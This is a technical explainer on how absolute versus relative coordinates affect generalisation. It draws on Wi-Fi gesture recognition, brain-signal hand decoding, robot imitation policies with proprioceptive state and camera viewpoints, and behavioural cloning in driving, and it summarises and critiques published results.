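A Wi-Fi receiver picks up signals directly from the transmitter and reflected off walls, furniture and people. When a hand moves, the path of its reflection gets longer or shorter, and the frequency of the reflected signal shifts slightly, as a siren's pitch does when an ambulance passes. This Doppler shift depends only on the part of the hand's velocity that changes the length of the path from the transmitter to the hand to the receiver. The same gesture therefore produces different shifts when the person stands elsewhere or faces another way.

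Widar3.0 is a gesture-recognition system that corrects for this by estimating velocities in a frame fixed to the person's body. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Hands-on Wireless Sensing with Wi-Fi*, derive its body-coordinate velocity profile. They first convert the known positions of the transmitter and the receivers into this body frame, whose first axis points the way the person faces. If the transmitter is at (xₜ, yₜ), at distance dₜ from the person, and the receiver is at (xᵣ, yᵣ), at distance dᵣ, a body part with velocity (vₓ, vᵧ) shifts the frequency by

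f = aₓ·vₓ + aᵧ·vᵧ

where

aₓ = (1/λ)·(xₜ/dₜ + xᵣ/dᵣ)

aᵧ = (1/λ)·(yₜ/dₜ + yᵣ/dᵣ)

and λ is the wavelength, about 5 cm for Wi-Fi signals near 5.8 gigahertz. The shift is positive when the path gets shorter.

Suppose a man faces the transmitter from 2 metres away, with receiver A 2 metres to his left and receiver B 2 metres to his right. The coefficients aₓ and aᵧ are both 20 per metre for receiver A, and are 20 and −20 per metre for receiver B. The table shows the shifts when his hand moves at 1 metre per second.

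| Direction he faces and movement of his hand | Shift at receiver A | Shift at receiver B |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the transmitter, pushing forward | 20 Hz | 20 Hz |
| Facing the transmitter, sweeping left | 20 Hz | −20 Hz |
| Facing receiver A, pushing forward | 20 Hz | −20 Hz |

The last two rows are identical, because his hand moves in the same direction in the room. A program that receives only these two shifts cannot tell a push from a sweep. Once it also knows that he has turned to face receiver A, it can place the transmitter at (0, −2), receiver A at (2, 0) and receiver B at (−2, 0) in his body frame. The equations become

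20vₓ − 20vᵧ = 20

−20vₓ − 20vᵧ = −20

and their solution is (1, 0), a forward push.

In a real gesture, the hand, forearm and upper arm move at different velocities at the same time. The profile V is therefore a grid with one cell for each possible velocity, and the value in a cell is the power of the reflections from body parts moving at that velocity. For receiver i, the measured spectrum D⁽ⁱ⁾ lists the power at each frequency shift, and

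D⁽ⁱ⁾ = c⁽ⁱ⁾·A⁽ⁱ⁾·V

The matrix A⁽ⁱ⁾ contains a 1 where a velocity produces a given shift at that receiver and a 0 elsewhere, so it adds up the power of all velocities with the same shift. The factor c⁽ⁱ⁾ accounts for signal loss along the path.

To recover V, the program searches for the profile that minimises

Σ |EMD(A⁽ⁱ⁾V, D⁽ⁱ⁾)| + η·‖V‖₀

summed over the receivers. EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how much power has to move, and how far, to turn one spectrum into the other. Power that lands in a neighbouring frequency bin because the grid is coarse therefore adds little to the total. The term ‖V‖₀ counts the velocities with any power, and η sets the penalty for each of them, so the search favours an explanation with few moving parts.

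The method has to be given the person's location and orientation. The profile also cannot represent static gestures. The system filters out signals without a Doppler shift to remove reflections from walls and furniture, and a hand held still produces no shift either. A raised palm and a raised fist would both leave an empty profile.

### Wi-Fi gestures in new rooms and orientations

Several later systems report similar or better transfer without the velocity profile. *WiFi-based Cross-Domain Gesture Recognition Using Attention Mechanism* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) combines the Doppler spectra from all the receivers into one image and trains an image network on it. The paper compares the network's accuracy with published figures for Widar3.0, WiHF, WiGRUNT and PAC-CSI on the same recordings. WiHF uses the rhythm with which a gesture speeds up and slows down, while WiGRUNT and PAC-CSI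 use the phase of the Wi-Fi signal.

| System | In-domain | Cross-domain | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widar3.0 | 92.7% | 92.4% | 0.3 |
| WiHF | 97.65% | 91.07% | 6.6 |
| WiGRUNT | 99.71% | 93.73% | 6.0 |
| PAC-CSI | 99.46% | 96.47% | 3.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 99.72% | 97.61% | 2.1 |

Widar3.0 lost the least accuracy between the two tests, as expected from its design, but it also had the lowest in-domain accuracy. The profile may discard details that help to identify a gesture, or its classifier may be weaker. Liu and colleagues favour the second explanation. Deciding between them would require comparing both inputs with the same network.

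Liu and colleagues' network already receives velocity information, because a Doppler shift is a rate of change, so this comparison does not test positions against velocities either. Their filter keeps only shifts between 2 and 60 Hz, which removes most reflections from stationary objects and probably helps when the furniture changes. Their method differs from Widar3.0 mainly in the coordinate frame, because each of their spectra describes motion relative to one transmitter and receiver, while Widar3.0 describes it relative to the person.

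The difficulty of these tests depends on how Liu and colleagues split their data, which covers six gestures performed by 14 people in a classroom, a hall and an office. For the in-domain figure, they trained on 90% of a room's recordings and tested on the other 10%, so the same people, locations and orientations could appear in both sets. For the cross-domain figure, they trained on two rooms and tested on the third. The numbers of people per room add up to 14, so each person was apparently recorded in only one room, and holding out a room also held out its users.

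Accuracy was 99.26% in the hall, 97.38% in the office and 96.18% in the classroom. The classroom supplied more than half of the recordings, so the model tested there had the least training data, which may explain some of the difference.

Moving to a new room is a mild test of the problem the velocity profile was meant to solve, because the recordings from all three rooms share the same five locations and five orientations. Training in two of the rooms therefore covered every gesture from every angle used in the third.

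Liu and colleagues tested new locations and orientations separately, after combining the data from all the rooms. Average accuracy was 98.51% at held-out locations and 92.36% at held-out orientations. The accuracies for the five individual orientations were 83.52%, 95.93%, 97.23%, 98.07% and 87.04%.

The two low figures belong to the orientations at either end of the range. Liu and colleagues point out that at each of these the person's body blocks three of the six receivers, which then mostly record reflections from the torso. Changing the coordinate frame cannot restore the signals that were blocked. However, blocking may not fully explain the low figures, because WiGRUNT scored 90.89% and 93.22% at the same two orientations. Its average over all five orientations was 93.8%, slightly above that of Liu and colleagues. The Doppler network may therefore also have learned patterns that depend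 on orientation.

### Decoding hand movements from brain signals

A brain decoder receives electrical signals from the brain and estimates how the person's hand is moving. Here the choice between positions and velocities applies to the decoder's output. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Motion, Refining Trajectories*, trained the same basic network to produce different outputs on three public datasets. Two of the datasets used scalp EEG. In the grasping dataset, 12 people reached for an object, lifted it and returned the hand to rest, and in the arm dataset, 20 people made 30 kinds of movement. In the third, the joystick dataset, four patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain followed a target around a circle.

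One version of the network predicted positions directly. Another predicted both positions and velocities but used only the positions for its output. A third predicted velocities, which the program summed to obtain positions. The full system starts from these summed velocities and adds a second network, which takes the rough path and the processed brain signals and learns how much to correct each step.

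Shen and colleagues measured the correlation between the estimated and true paths, where 1 is a perfect match. In the table, "same person" means new trials from someone in the training data, and "pooled" means new trials after training on everyone together. The arm dataset has no separate "same person" result.

| Test | Positions | Positions and velocities | Summed velocities | Summed and corrected |
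|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping, same person | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.886 | 0.914 |
| Grasping, new person | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.800 | 0.841 |
| Joystick, same person | 0.849 | 0.860 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| Joystick, new person | 0.361 | 0.357 | 0.689 | 0.719 |
| Arm, pooled | 0.259 | 0.187 | 0.471 | 0.530 |
| Arm, new person | 0.268 | 0.282 | 0.369 | 0.430 |

Summing velocities improved transfer most clearly in the joystick results. Positions did slightly better than summed velocities for the same person, but for a new person the correlation fell by 0.49 with positions and by only 0.13 with summed velocities. The dataset has only four people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Training the network to predict velocities as an additional task did not help in this test, which suggests that the output has to be computed from the velocities.

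This advantage cannot come from removing a location shortcut, because Shen and colleagues measured every position relative to the hand's position at the start of the trial. That had already removed any constant offset from all four versions.

The network receives at most five seconds of brain signals at a time. To give a position late in a trial, it has to work out how far the hand has travelled since a start that may fall outside that window. For a velocity, it has to infer only the movement at that moment. Shen and colleagues argue that velocity is less closely tied to the space and structure of a particular task. They also cite earlier findings that the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement, encodes direction and speed.

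Correlation doesn't capture all of the error, because a predicted path can have the right shape and still be far from the true one. The next table gives the root-mean-square error for new people. Each dataset has its own units, so only numbers within a row are comparable.

| Dataset | Positions | Positions and velocities | Summed velocities | Summed and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 4.0 | 3.7 | 20.8 | 5.8 |
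| Arm | 129 | 122 | 87 | 79 |
| Joystick | 20,412 | 20,363 | 13,465 | 8,495 |

In the grasping data, summing predicted velocities gave an error about five times as large as predicting positions directly, because small velocity errors accumulate into drift. The correction removed most of this drift, but the error was still larger than with direct position prediction. On the other two datasets, summed velocities were more accurate than direct position prediction for new people, even without the correction.

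The grasping data may favour positions because everyone makes nearly the same movement. Shen and colleagues found that a fixed average path, calculated without any brain signals, also had a high correlation and a low error. A decoder could therefore score well by estimating how far the trial has progressed and outputting the usual hand position at that point. This would be a time-based shortcut, like the block cues in the EEG dispute over object recognition. Testing on a new person would not reveal it, because they reach, lift and return in the same order. Switching to velocities would not remove it either, because the usual velocity at each moment is just as predictable as the usual position.

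Shen and colleagues also trained the network on one dataset and then adjusted all its weights using part of another. They tried six pairings of datasets, with four amounts of new data for each. The corrected system had the highest average correlation in 21 of these 24 tests and the lowest average error in 23.

Velocities alone did not always transfer well from one task to another in these tests. After training on the joystick data and adjustment on 10% of the arm data, the correlation was 0.07 with positions, 0.01 with summed velocities and 0.34 with the correction.

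Transfer also worked better in one direction than the other. When Shen and colleagues trained on the joystick data and then retrained only the correction network on 10% of the arm data, the correlation was 0.454, compared with 0.192 for a system trained from scratch on all the arm data. In the opposite direction, retraining only the correction network on 10% of the joystick data gave 0.357, compared with 0.730 for a system trained from scratch on the same 10%.

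The transfer succeeded even though the correlation between the joystick velocities and the arm movements was close to zero before any retraining. At least some of the benefit must therefore have come from reusing the way the network processes brain signals.

### Absolute coordinates in motion generation

In some tasks, absolute coordinates work better and create no obvious risk of a location shortcut. Programs that generate human movement from a written description, such as "a person walks forward and sits down", commonly record how the pelvis has moved since the previous frame and where the other joints are relative to the pelvis. In *Absolute Coordinates Make Motion Generation Easy* (2025), Meng and colleagues instead gave the positions of all the joints in one global coordinate system. The generated movements were more realistic and matched the descriptions better.

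A text-to-motion model generates movement from text, so it cannot use a recording's location to guess a label. HumanML3D, the standard dataset for this task, also shifts and rotates every recording so that the person starts at the same point, facing the same way. Its global coordinates therefore contain no information about where in the studio the person stood or which way they originally faced, and describing each step relative to the previous one removes nothing further of that kind. Using relative steps does require the model to sum the pelvis's movements to find where the person ends up, so errors can accumulate.

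## Trials on physical robots

Engineers often train robot arms by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task many times, and a network learns to predict the person's next command from the sensor readings just before it. The trained network, or policy, usually receives camera images and the proprioceptive state, which is the robot's readings of its own joint angles and hand pose. These readings are precise, but they are absolute coordinates, so they can tie a learned skill to the place where the demonstrations happened. Because the robot acts on the policy's predictions, a shortcut can cause a missed grasp or a collision.

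### How a robot memorises a path

Suppose a woman teaches a robot to pick up a pen from a table that is always 80 cm high. She lowers the gripper and closes it when the pen is between the fingers. In every recording, the gripper closes about 81 cm above the floor, so the rule "close the gripper at 81 cm" predicts her command as well as "close the gripper when the pen is between the fingers". The network needs only one number from the state to apply the first rule, but it has to analyse an image to apply the second.

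A policy that had learned the height rule would close the gripper 8 cm above the pen on a table 72 cm high, and would push the gripper down into the top of a table 90 cm high. A policy can also chain such rules, moving left at one hand position and opening the gripper at another, so that it replays the demonstrated path whatever the cameras show. It will pass every test in which the table and the objects stay where they were.

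### Changing the height of the table

In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) recorded 300 demonstrations, about five hours in all, of a robot putting a pen into a holder on an 80 cm table. They used the recordings to adapt π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, and ran 30 trials at each of three table heights. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task.

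| Input besides the camera images | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| State, shifted by the change in table height | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| State, with random errors of up to 5 cm in the height | 30/30 | 24/30 | 11/30 |
| No state | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
| No state, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

The second row is the most direct evidence about the cause. Zhao and colleagues shifted the state by the change in table height, so the policy received the numbers it would have received at 80 cm, and it succeeded every time. The cameras still showed a table at the wrong height, which evidently did not matter. The shift is a simple re-encoding that amounts to measuring the hand's height from the table top, but it required knowing the height of each table.

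These trials suggest but do not prove that the policy was replaying a path. In training, a given close-up of the pen always came with the same height reading, and the new tables broke that pairing. The policy may instead have responded erratically to combinations absent from its training data, as a pedestrian forecaster can when a path starts outside the familiar range. Under either explanation, the policy depended on the height reading, which is irrelevant to how to pick up a pen.

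Random errors of up to 5 cm made the height reading a less reliable cue. This remedy may have worked only partly because the test tables differed from the training height by more than that, one being 8 cm lower and the other 10 cm higher. With 30 trials per cell, the intermediate results are imprecise. A score of 17/30, for example, is compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 70%. The difference between 0/30 and 30/30 is far too large to be due to chance.

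Two other widely used policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, also scored zero at the new heights with the state as input. Without it, ACT scored 93% and Diffusion Policy 87%. Over all the tasks, removing the state raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% when the researchers moved things sideways. The sideways tests included two harder tasks: folding a shirt, where success rose from 18% to 83%, and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator, where it rose from 12% to 78%.

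In the original arrangement, removing the state made almost no difference, so tests done only there would have given no reason to suspect it. All three simple tasks stayed at 100%, shirt-folding fell from 100% to 97%, and bottle-fetching rose from 90% to 93%.

The coordinate frame of the state also matters when a skill is transferred from one robot to another. Zhao and colleagues trained policies to fold shirts on a pair of arms, measuring hand positions from the table. They then retrained the policies with 100 demonstrations on a human-like robot that measured positions from its own body. After 5,000 training steps, the policy that did not take the state as input succeeded in 70% of trials, and the one that did succeeded in 33%. After 10,000 steps, the figures were 97% and 77%.

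### Relative movements and a wider view

A policy that doesn't receive the robot's state as input can still depend on the robot's position through its commands. Zhao and colleagues compared four kinds of command in such policies. All four scored 100% in the original arrangement. Policies that commanded small movements of the hand scored 98% at new table heights and 58% after sideways shifts. Those that commanded absolute hand positions, absolute joint angles or changes in joint angle scored zero in both tests.

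Absolute commands fail for the same reason as the height rule. If the wrist camera shows the same close-up of the pen at two table heights, a policy that has learned to answer "move the hand to 81 cm" will do so at both. Changes in joint angle look safer because they are relative, but their effect depends on the angles the joints already have:

Δp = f(Δθ, θ)

Here θ stands for the current joint angles, Δθ for the commanded change and Δp for the resulting movement of the hand. Suppose a straight arm 60 cm long rotates up 5° at the shoulder. If the arm starts horizontal, the hand rises about 5 cm. If it starts 60° below the horizontal, the same rotation raises the hand only 2.8 cm and moves it 4.4 cm forward. A policy that receives the same image in both cases and outputs the same command will miss in one of them.

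A command such as "move the hand 2 cm down" means the same thing at every height, and the robot's control software works out the joint angles. If the table and the hand both start 8 cm lower, the whole path is 8 cm lower, which is the equivariance the task requires.

With the state as input, a robot can carry a pen to a holder outside its camera's view, because the holder was always in the same place in training. A policy without the state has to find the holder in the images, so its cameras also have to show more of the scene. Zhao and colleagues therefore varied the cameras, again using policies without the state.

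| Cameras | New table heights | Holder moved sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead only | 22% | 13% |
| Overhead and one ordinary wrist camera | 87% | 27% |
| Overhead and two ordinary wrist cameras | 92% | 40% |
| Overhead and one wide-angle wrist camera | 92% | 50% |
| Overhead and two wide-angle wrist cameras | 98% | 58% |
| Two wide-angle wrist cameras only | 100% | 100% |

The second row gives 87%, but the same paper elsewhere reports 47 successes in 60 trials (78%) for what appears to be the same arrangement, so small differences in this table mean little. Surprisingly, removing a camera improved the results in the last row. An overhead camera is fixed to the room, so an object's position in its image is another form of absolute coordinate, whereas a wrist camera moves with the hand and shows objects relative to it.

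The overhead camera's effect was clearer with larger changes. With the table at 100 cm, the policy that used all the cameras never succeeded, while the one that used only wrist cameras always did. With the holder 20 cm from its usual place, the all-camera policy scored 0% and the wrist-camera policy scored 80%. Zhao and colleagues also doubled the height at which the holder stood, which changes the scene's layout as well as its position, and the policies scored 47% and 87% respectively.

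Removing the state and the overhead camera leaves other context features in the images. Zhao and colleagues warn that moving the robot and its table to a new background may require further training. On two-armed robots, an idle arm sometimes moved unexpectedly when its camera showed something unfamiliar.

### Measuring from the start of the episode

Another remedy is to keep the state but measure it from a different origin. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, tested this on a robot arm that slides along a horizontal and a vertical rail behind a convenience store's shelves. The robot has to pick up a bottle and stand it upright on the shelf. The rail readings depend on which shelf and bottle the arm is facing, but the movement it needs is much the same everywhere.

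Let sₜ be the position on the rails at time t, s₀ the position at the start of the episode, and aₜ₊ₖ the target position k steps after t. The policy predicts a sequence of these targets at once. In the table's example, the arm started at 120 cm on the vertical rail, is now at 135 cm and should move to 140 cm.

| Encoding | State | Target | State in the example | Target in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
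| Absolute | sₜ | aₜ₊ₖ | 135 cm | 140 cm |
| From the start of the episode | sₜ − s₀ | aₜ₊ₖ − s₀ | 15 cm | 20 cm |
| No rail state | none | aₜ₊ₖ − sₜ | none | 5 cm |

All three versions kept the arm's joint angles as absolute values, because these do not depend on where the arm is on the rails. The horizontal reading hardly changed within an episode, so in the absolute version it did little more than identify the place. Subtracting the starting value made it roughly zero in every episode.

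Alvarez and colleagues trained an ACT policy for each encoding on 2,500 demonstrations (about 70 hours). They gave each trial one point each for grasping the bottle, turning it upright, putting its base on the shelf and letting go without the bottle falling over. The new conditions combined rail positions absent from training with unfamiliar types of bottle.

| Encoding | Mean score, familiar conditions | Mean score, new conditions | Success, familiar conditions | Success, new conditions |
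|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.75 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| From the start of the episode | 3.30 | 2.94 | 50% | 25% |
| No rail state | 2.25 | 2.56 | 20% | 20% |

With the absolute version, the robot moved so dangerously in the new conditions that the researchers stopped the test and assigned scores of zero.

The policy with absolute readings also did poorly in familiar conditions, where it grasped the bottle six times and completed the task once. A policy that relied on a location shortcut should have done well there, so shortcut learning is not the whole explanation. Alvarez and colleagues suggest that starting every episode at zero removes variation that the network would otherwise have to learn, so it learns more efficiently from all the demonstrations. With absolute readings, it may have to learn the same lift again for each shelf, as Charniak's agents had to learn about a wall separately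 for each square. The demonstrations also came from two environments with shelves in different places, so the same rail reading could require different movements.

The comparison between the two relative versions is less certain. The paper mentions 36 trials for the version without the rail state, and the percentages are consistent with about 20 trials in familiar conditions and 16 in new ones. In familiar conditions, that would mean 10 successes with the rail state and 4 without it. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten. The version with the rail state also had the higher mean score, and Alvarez and colleagues report that the version without it drifted in the stages that required precision. Knowing how far the arm has risen since the start probably helps in those stages.

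The success rate with start-of-episode coordinates fell from 50% to 25% in the new conditions. These coordinates exclude the starting position on the rails from the state, so something else must have caused the drop, perhaps the new bottles, the images or chance.

These coordinates could also create a new shortcut. If the demonstrator always starts with the arm 15 cm below the point where the bottle has to be, the policy can learn "rise 15 cm and release" without using visual input. It would then fail whenever the robot started a little higher or lower relative to the shelf, and the trials did not test for this separately. Measuring positions relative to the bottle, as Derstroff and colleagues did with objects in simulation, would avoid the problem but requires a system that locates the bottle reliably.

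Alvarez and colleagues leave open whether the method works for joints that rotate. The 60 cm arm example suggests a difficulty. Subtracting the starting angle removes the information about whether the arm began horizontal or pointing down, so the policy cannot determine where a further turn will take the hand.

### Evidence in favour of absolute targets

Shridhar, Lo and James (2024), in *Generative Image as Action Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about commands. In their system, GENIMA, an image generator draws coloured spheres on the camera pictures to show where the robot's joints should be a moment later, and a second network turns the spheres into joint commands. The researchers tried several kinds of command on three simulated tasks, and absolute joint positions worked best. They explain that errors accumulate when each command is a change from the last, and that commands for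 the hand work badly for curved movements, such as opening the lid of a box.

The accumulated error is the same drift that comes from summing velocities. Its effect depends on whether the robot can correct it. If the cameras show the pen and the gripper, the policy can correct a 1 cm error with its next command, but it cannot correct an error that the cameras do not show.

GENIMA's comparison was also unlikely to show the advantage of relative commands, because its cameras and workspace were the same in training and testing. The physical trials, with nine tasks and five attempts at each, did not compare kinds of command. GENIMA's absolute targets also appear in the image, next to the objects. In a test with a saucepan, Shridhar and colleagues found that their system could reach parts of the table that had few training examples, where an ordinary ACT policy struggled. They attribute this to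 representing the image and the action in the same space.

The commands ranked differently in a simulation study with changing camera positions. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) converted one set of demonstrations into four kinds of command and checked that each version could replay them with over 99% success. Policies trained on relative hand movements performed best, and those trained on absolute joint angles or absolute hand positions were noticeably worse. They computed the relative movements by subtracting successive absolute positions and added them up again during the test, so errors could accumulate here too, but using relative commands evidently helped more than this accumulation hurt.

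A policy can be made to depend less on the state without removing it. *When Would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu et al., 2026) and ReViP (2026) both keep the state and rebalance its influence. The bottle trials suggest a reason to try this, since the version that kept a rail reading did better than the one without it. A record of recent movements could also supply such information, but a policy can then learn to copy its own past motion.

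### Cameras in new places

A fixed camera creates a similar problem to a fixed robot base. The policy has to turn camera images into arm movements, and the right conversion depends on where the camera is placed. To reach a cup on the left of the image, the hand may have to move left, right or forwards.

Jiang and colleagues suspected that policies infer the camera's position from the background. If the robot is bolted to a table, the table's edge shows where the camera is relative to the robot. This cue stops working if someone moves the robot along the table.

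This explanation was tested on six simulated tasks, each built in two versions. In one, the robot, table and floor kept the same arrangement. In the other, the robot's position on the table and the table's position on the floor varied at random. Camera placement varied widely in both. ACT policies did worse on all six tasks when the arrangement varied. Some of that loss could come from the greater variety of scenes, which makes any task harder to learn. But telling the policy where the camera was helped most when the background was no longer a reliable guide to the camera's position, which supports the idea that policies rely on the background.

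Jiang and colleagues supplied this information for every pixel. Each pixel corresponds to a line of sight through the room, which they describe by its direction d and by

m = p × d

where p is any point on the line, such as the camera's centre, and × is the cross product. Sliding p along the line does not change m, so the six numbers in d and m describe the line itself. All the measurements use one fixed frame. The extra input improved success for three policies on all six tasks, by between 0.4 and 34.8 percentage points. Without it, policies needed several times as many training cameras to reach the same performance.

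Trials on a physical arm with three tasks, such as hanging a mug, confirmed the benefit of giving policies the camera's position. The arm was too heavy to move around, so green cloth covered the background to hide its cues. Both policies tested did better on every task with the camera's position, though each result comes from only 21 trials.

Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, argue that a policy needs information about where the things in the image are relative to the robot, rather than about where the camera is. They give each token in their transformer policy a position in the frame of the robot's base. For an image patch, they calculate this position from the camera's location and a depth measurement. For the state, they use the gripper's position, and for each future action, they use the position the gripper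 would have reached by then.

RoPE encodes the positions, so attention depends on the differences between them. If the gripper is at (50, 0, 30) cm and a cupboard handle is at (60, 10, 10) cm, the difference is (10, 10, −20) cm whichever side the camera views them from. A fourth number gives each token's position in time.

Nakura and colleagues compared this with three alternatives in simulation, keeping the rest of the policy as similar as possible. The cabinet figures are how far the robot opened a door, as a percentage of what an expert program achieved. The other figures are success rates.

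| Position information | Cabinet, fixed cameras | Cabinet, varied cameras | Placing a can, varied cameras | Assembling a square part, varied cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column in the image | 59.1 | 39.5 | 68.7 | 24.0 |
| The same, with lines of sight | 63.6 | 39.5 | 68.0 | 22.7 |
| Images redrawn from standard viewpoints | 59.1 | 52.8 | 62.0 | 32.0 |
| Positions in the robot's frame | 69.1 | 64.4 | 96.7 | 29.3 |

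Expressing positions in the robot's frame led to the smallest drop in performance when the cameras varied, and also gave the best result with fixed cameras. Redrawing the images, a form of canonicalization, helped with the cabinet and did slightly better on the assembly task. However, it leaves holes where the original cameras had no view, and networks trained on ordinary photographs handle these holes poorly.

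The lines of sight barely helped when the cameras varied, in contrast to Jiang and colleagues' results. Nakura and colleagues' policies also received the robot's state, which Jiang and colleagues had left out, and the cabinet policy had a wrist camera as well. Either input might have reduced the need for information about the other cameras.

The coordinates were not enough without image detail. When the researchers compressed each image into a single summary before the policy chose its action, the score on the cabinet task fell from 64.4 to about 35 with varied cameras but stayed between 55 and 60 with fixed cameras. With cameras outside the training range, the full system scored 51.4, compared with 45.6 for redrawn images and 29.8 for lines of sight.

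The researchers then trained policies entirely in simulation to open microwaves and tested them on a physical arm, with 30 trials per policy across three camera arrangements. The robot-frame policy grasped the door more often and opened it further than the policies with redrawn images or lines of sight. The method needs calibrated cameras and depth measurements during both training and use. It tolerated calibration errors of the size the researchers expect in practice, but performance declined as the depth measurements became noisier.

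This remedy addresses the camera's position but not the robot's own state. The policy still receives the hand's position measured from the base, so it could in principle learn the height rule from the pen experiment, and the camera tests would not reveal it.

Jang, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AxisGuide*, also keep the state, and they address the link between the picture and the commands. Even relative hand movements use the directions of the robot's base, and the policy has to discover which way "forward" points in each picture. Jang and colleagues draw the three directions as arrows from the gripper, in extra image channels. If Π converts a point in the room to a point in the picture and p is the position of the gripper, the arrow for direction e points along

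Π(p + δ·e) − Π(p)

where δ is a small step. They report gains of up to 20 percentage points when objects were at unfamiliar locations, in simulation and on a physical arm. The arrows add information that helps the network learn the intended rule, but do not stop it from using absolute positions.

### More varied demonstrations

The main alternative to changing the coordinates is collecting more varied data. If the table height and camera position vary independently of the task, neither can predict the right command. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines why large robot datasets often lack this independence. The best-known collection, Open X-Embodiment, combines demonstrations from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. The background therefore indicates which laboratory recorded a demonstration, and this narrows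 down the task. When three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three tried to pick up a can of cola, a task from a different laboratory's data.

Xing and colleagues express the problem with two collections of equal size that share neither tasks nor viewpoints. Let u be the task and v the viewpoint. Within each collection the two are independent, but knowing the viewpoint reveals which collection an example came from, which is one bit of information about the task. As a share of the average uncertainty in u and v, measured by the entropy H, this is

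2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

where I is the information that u and v share and C is the sum of the entropies of task and viewpoint within each collection. If each collection has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the share is 1, so the viewpoint gives away the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the share falls to a third. The viewpoint still reveals the collection, but that is no longer enough to choose among four tasks.

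In a trial on a physical arm, Xing and colleagues adapted π0 with demonstrations of one task from one camera position and a second task from another. When they asked for the second task from the first position, the policy carried out the first task. With the camera positions swapped in this way, it succeeded 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations of a third task from both positions raised success to 75%, and the policy no longer tended to perform the wrong task. Using software to generate images of each task from the other camera position raised success from 20% to 55%.

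More varied training data can also make shortcut learning worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. A smaller policy called MiniVLA then scored zero in out-of-distribution tests that used the same positions and viewpoints as before. The ten viewpoints had divided the data into ten separate pieces, and in each piece the policy could identify the task from the camera position.

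Robot-frame coordinates would probably not fully remove this shortcut. They give an object the same position from every camera, but images taken from the left and right still show different surfaces and different parts of the wall. A network could use those differences to identify the viewpoint and infer the task that went with it.

Varied demonstrations may also fail to help outside the range they cover. Zhao and colleagues tried them on the pen task, keeping the state as input and recording 30 demonstrations at each centimetre of table height from 75 to 84 cm. The policy succeeded in 12% of trials on tables of 72 and 90 cm. A policy trained without the state, at a single height, had succeeded in 98%. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, learned to find coins well outside the range they had trained on.

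In *InfiNoVA*, Gottam, Rueckert and Dave (2026) increased the variety of viewpoints without recording more demonstrations. They filmed a small robot arm with five synchronised cameras, reconstructed each moment in three dimensions, and rendered the scene from many other viewpoints. They paired each rendered image with the command the person gave at that moment, and left the wrist camera's images unchanged.

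| Training pictures for the pick-and-place task | Success from random viewpoints |
|---|---|
| One camera position | 6% |
| Five camera positions | 24% |
| Five positions and rendered views | 40% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials on the physical arm. The policy trained with one camera position scored 76% when the camera stayed there, so even dense coverage made up only about half of the drop caused by moving the camera.

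The quality of the artificial pictures mattered as much as their number. Over four tasks, the rendered views raised the average success rate at random viewpoints from 7.5% to 40.5%. VISTA, an earlier method that generates new views from a single picture, left it at 7.5%. Gottam and colleagues found that VISTA sometimes removed objects or added ones from other tasks. In one sequence, it replaced a bowl with a second cube while the robot was already holding the only real cube. The policy then learned to pair the person's command with a scene where the command made no sense.

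Rendered views need five cameras during recording and a few minutes of computing per demonstration, but they require no change to the policy and no camera calibration when the robot is in use. Robot-frame coordinates require that change and calibration, but not the five cameras or the added computing. Gottam and colleagues did not test a robot-frame policy, and Nakura and colleagues already varied the cameras in their training data, so neither study shows how far one remedy could replace the other.

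## Driving tests in which velocity is itself the shortcut

In driving, speed can itself be the shortcut, because it reveals what the driver was already doing, even though velocities helped some networks transfer to new streets and new people. Removing the joint readings from a robot arm took away a cue tied to one place, but a car's speed is not tied to any place. Moving the origin or rotating the axes does not change the speed, so a re-encoding that hides location leaves this cue in the data.

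### A car that never starts again

Many driving programs learn by behavioural cloning, which engineers also use to train robot arms. The network learns to predict the recorded driver's next action. Recordings often contain ten moments per second, and drivers rarely change their actions that quickly, so the next action nearly always resembles the last one.

Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then accelerates for 5 seconds. At ten frames a second, the rule "keep doing what the car is already doing" predicts the driver's action correctly in 349 of the 350 frames. It fails only in the frame where the light has turned green and the car is still standing. In the next frame the rule is right again, because the driver has pressed the pedal and the car is moving.

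When a network that has learned this rule controls the car, it applies no throttle after the light turns green because the speed is zero. A tenth of a second later the speed is still zero, so it again applies no throttle. The rule made only one mistake in 350 frames when the network was not in control, but now nobody else presses the pedal, so the car blocks the junction until someone intervenes.

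An open-loop test compares a model's predictions with recorded behaviour. A closed-loop test lets the model drive, so its actions affect its later inputs. The copying rule scores 99.7% in the open-loop test but fails the closed-loop test.

Engineers can't simply discard speed, because good driving depends on it. A car 20 metres from a stop line has to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared if it is travelling at 10 metres per second, but at only about 0.6 if it is travelling at 5. A single photograph of the road looks the same in both cases. A driving model therefore needs speed to decide how hard to brake, even though speed is a shortcut when the model is deciding whether to start moving.

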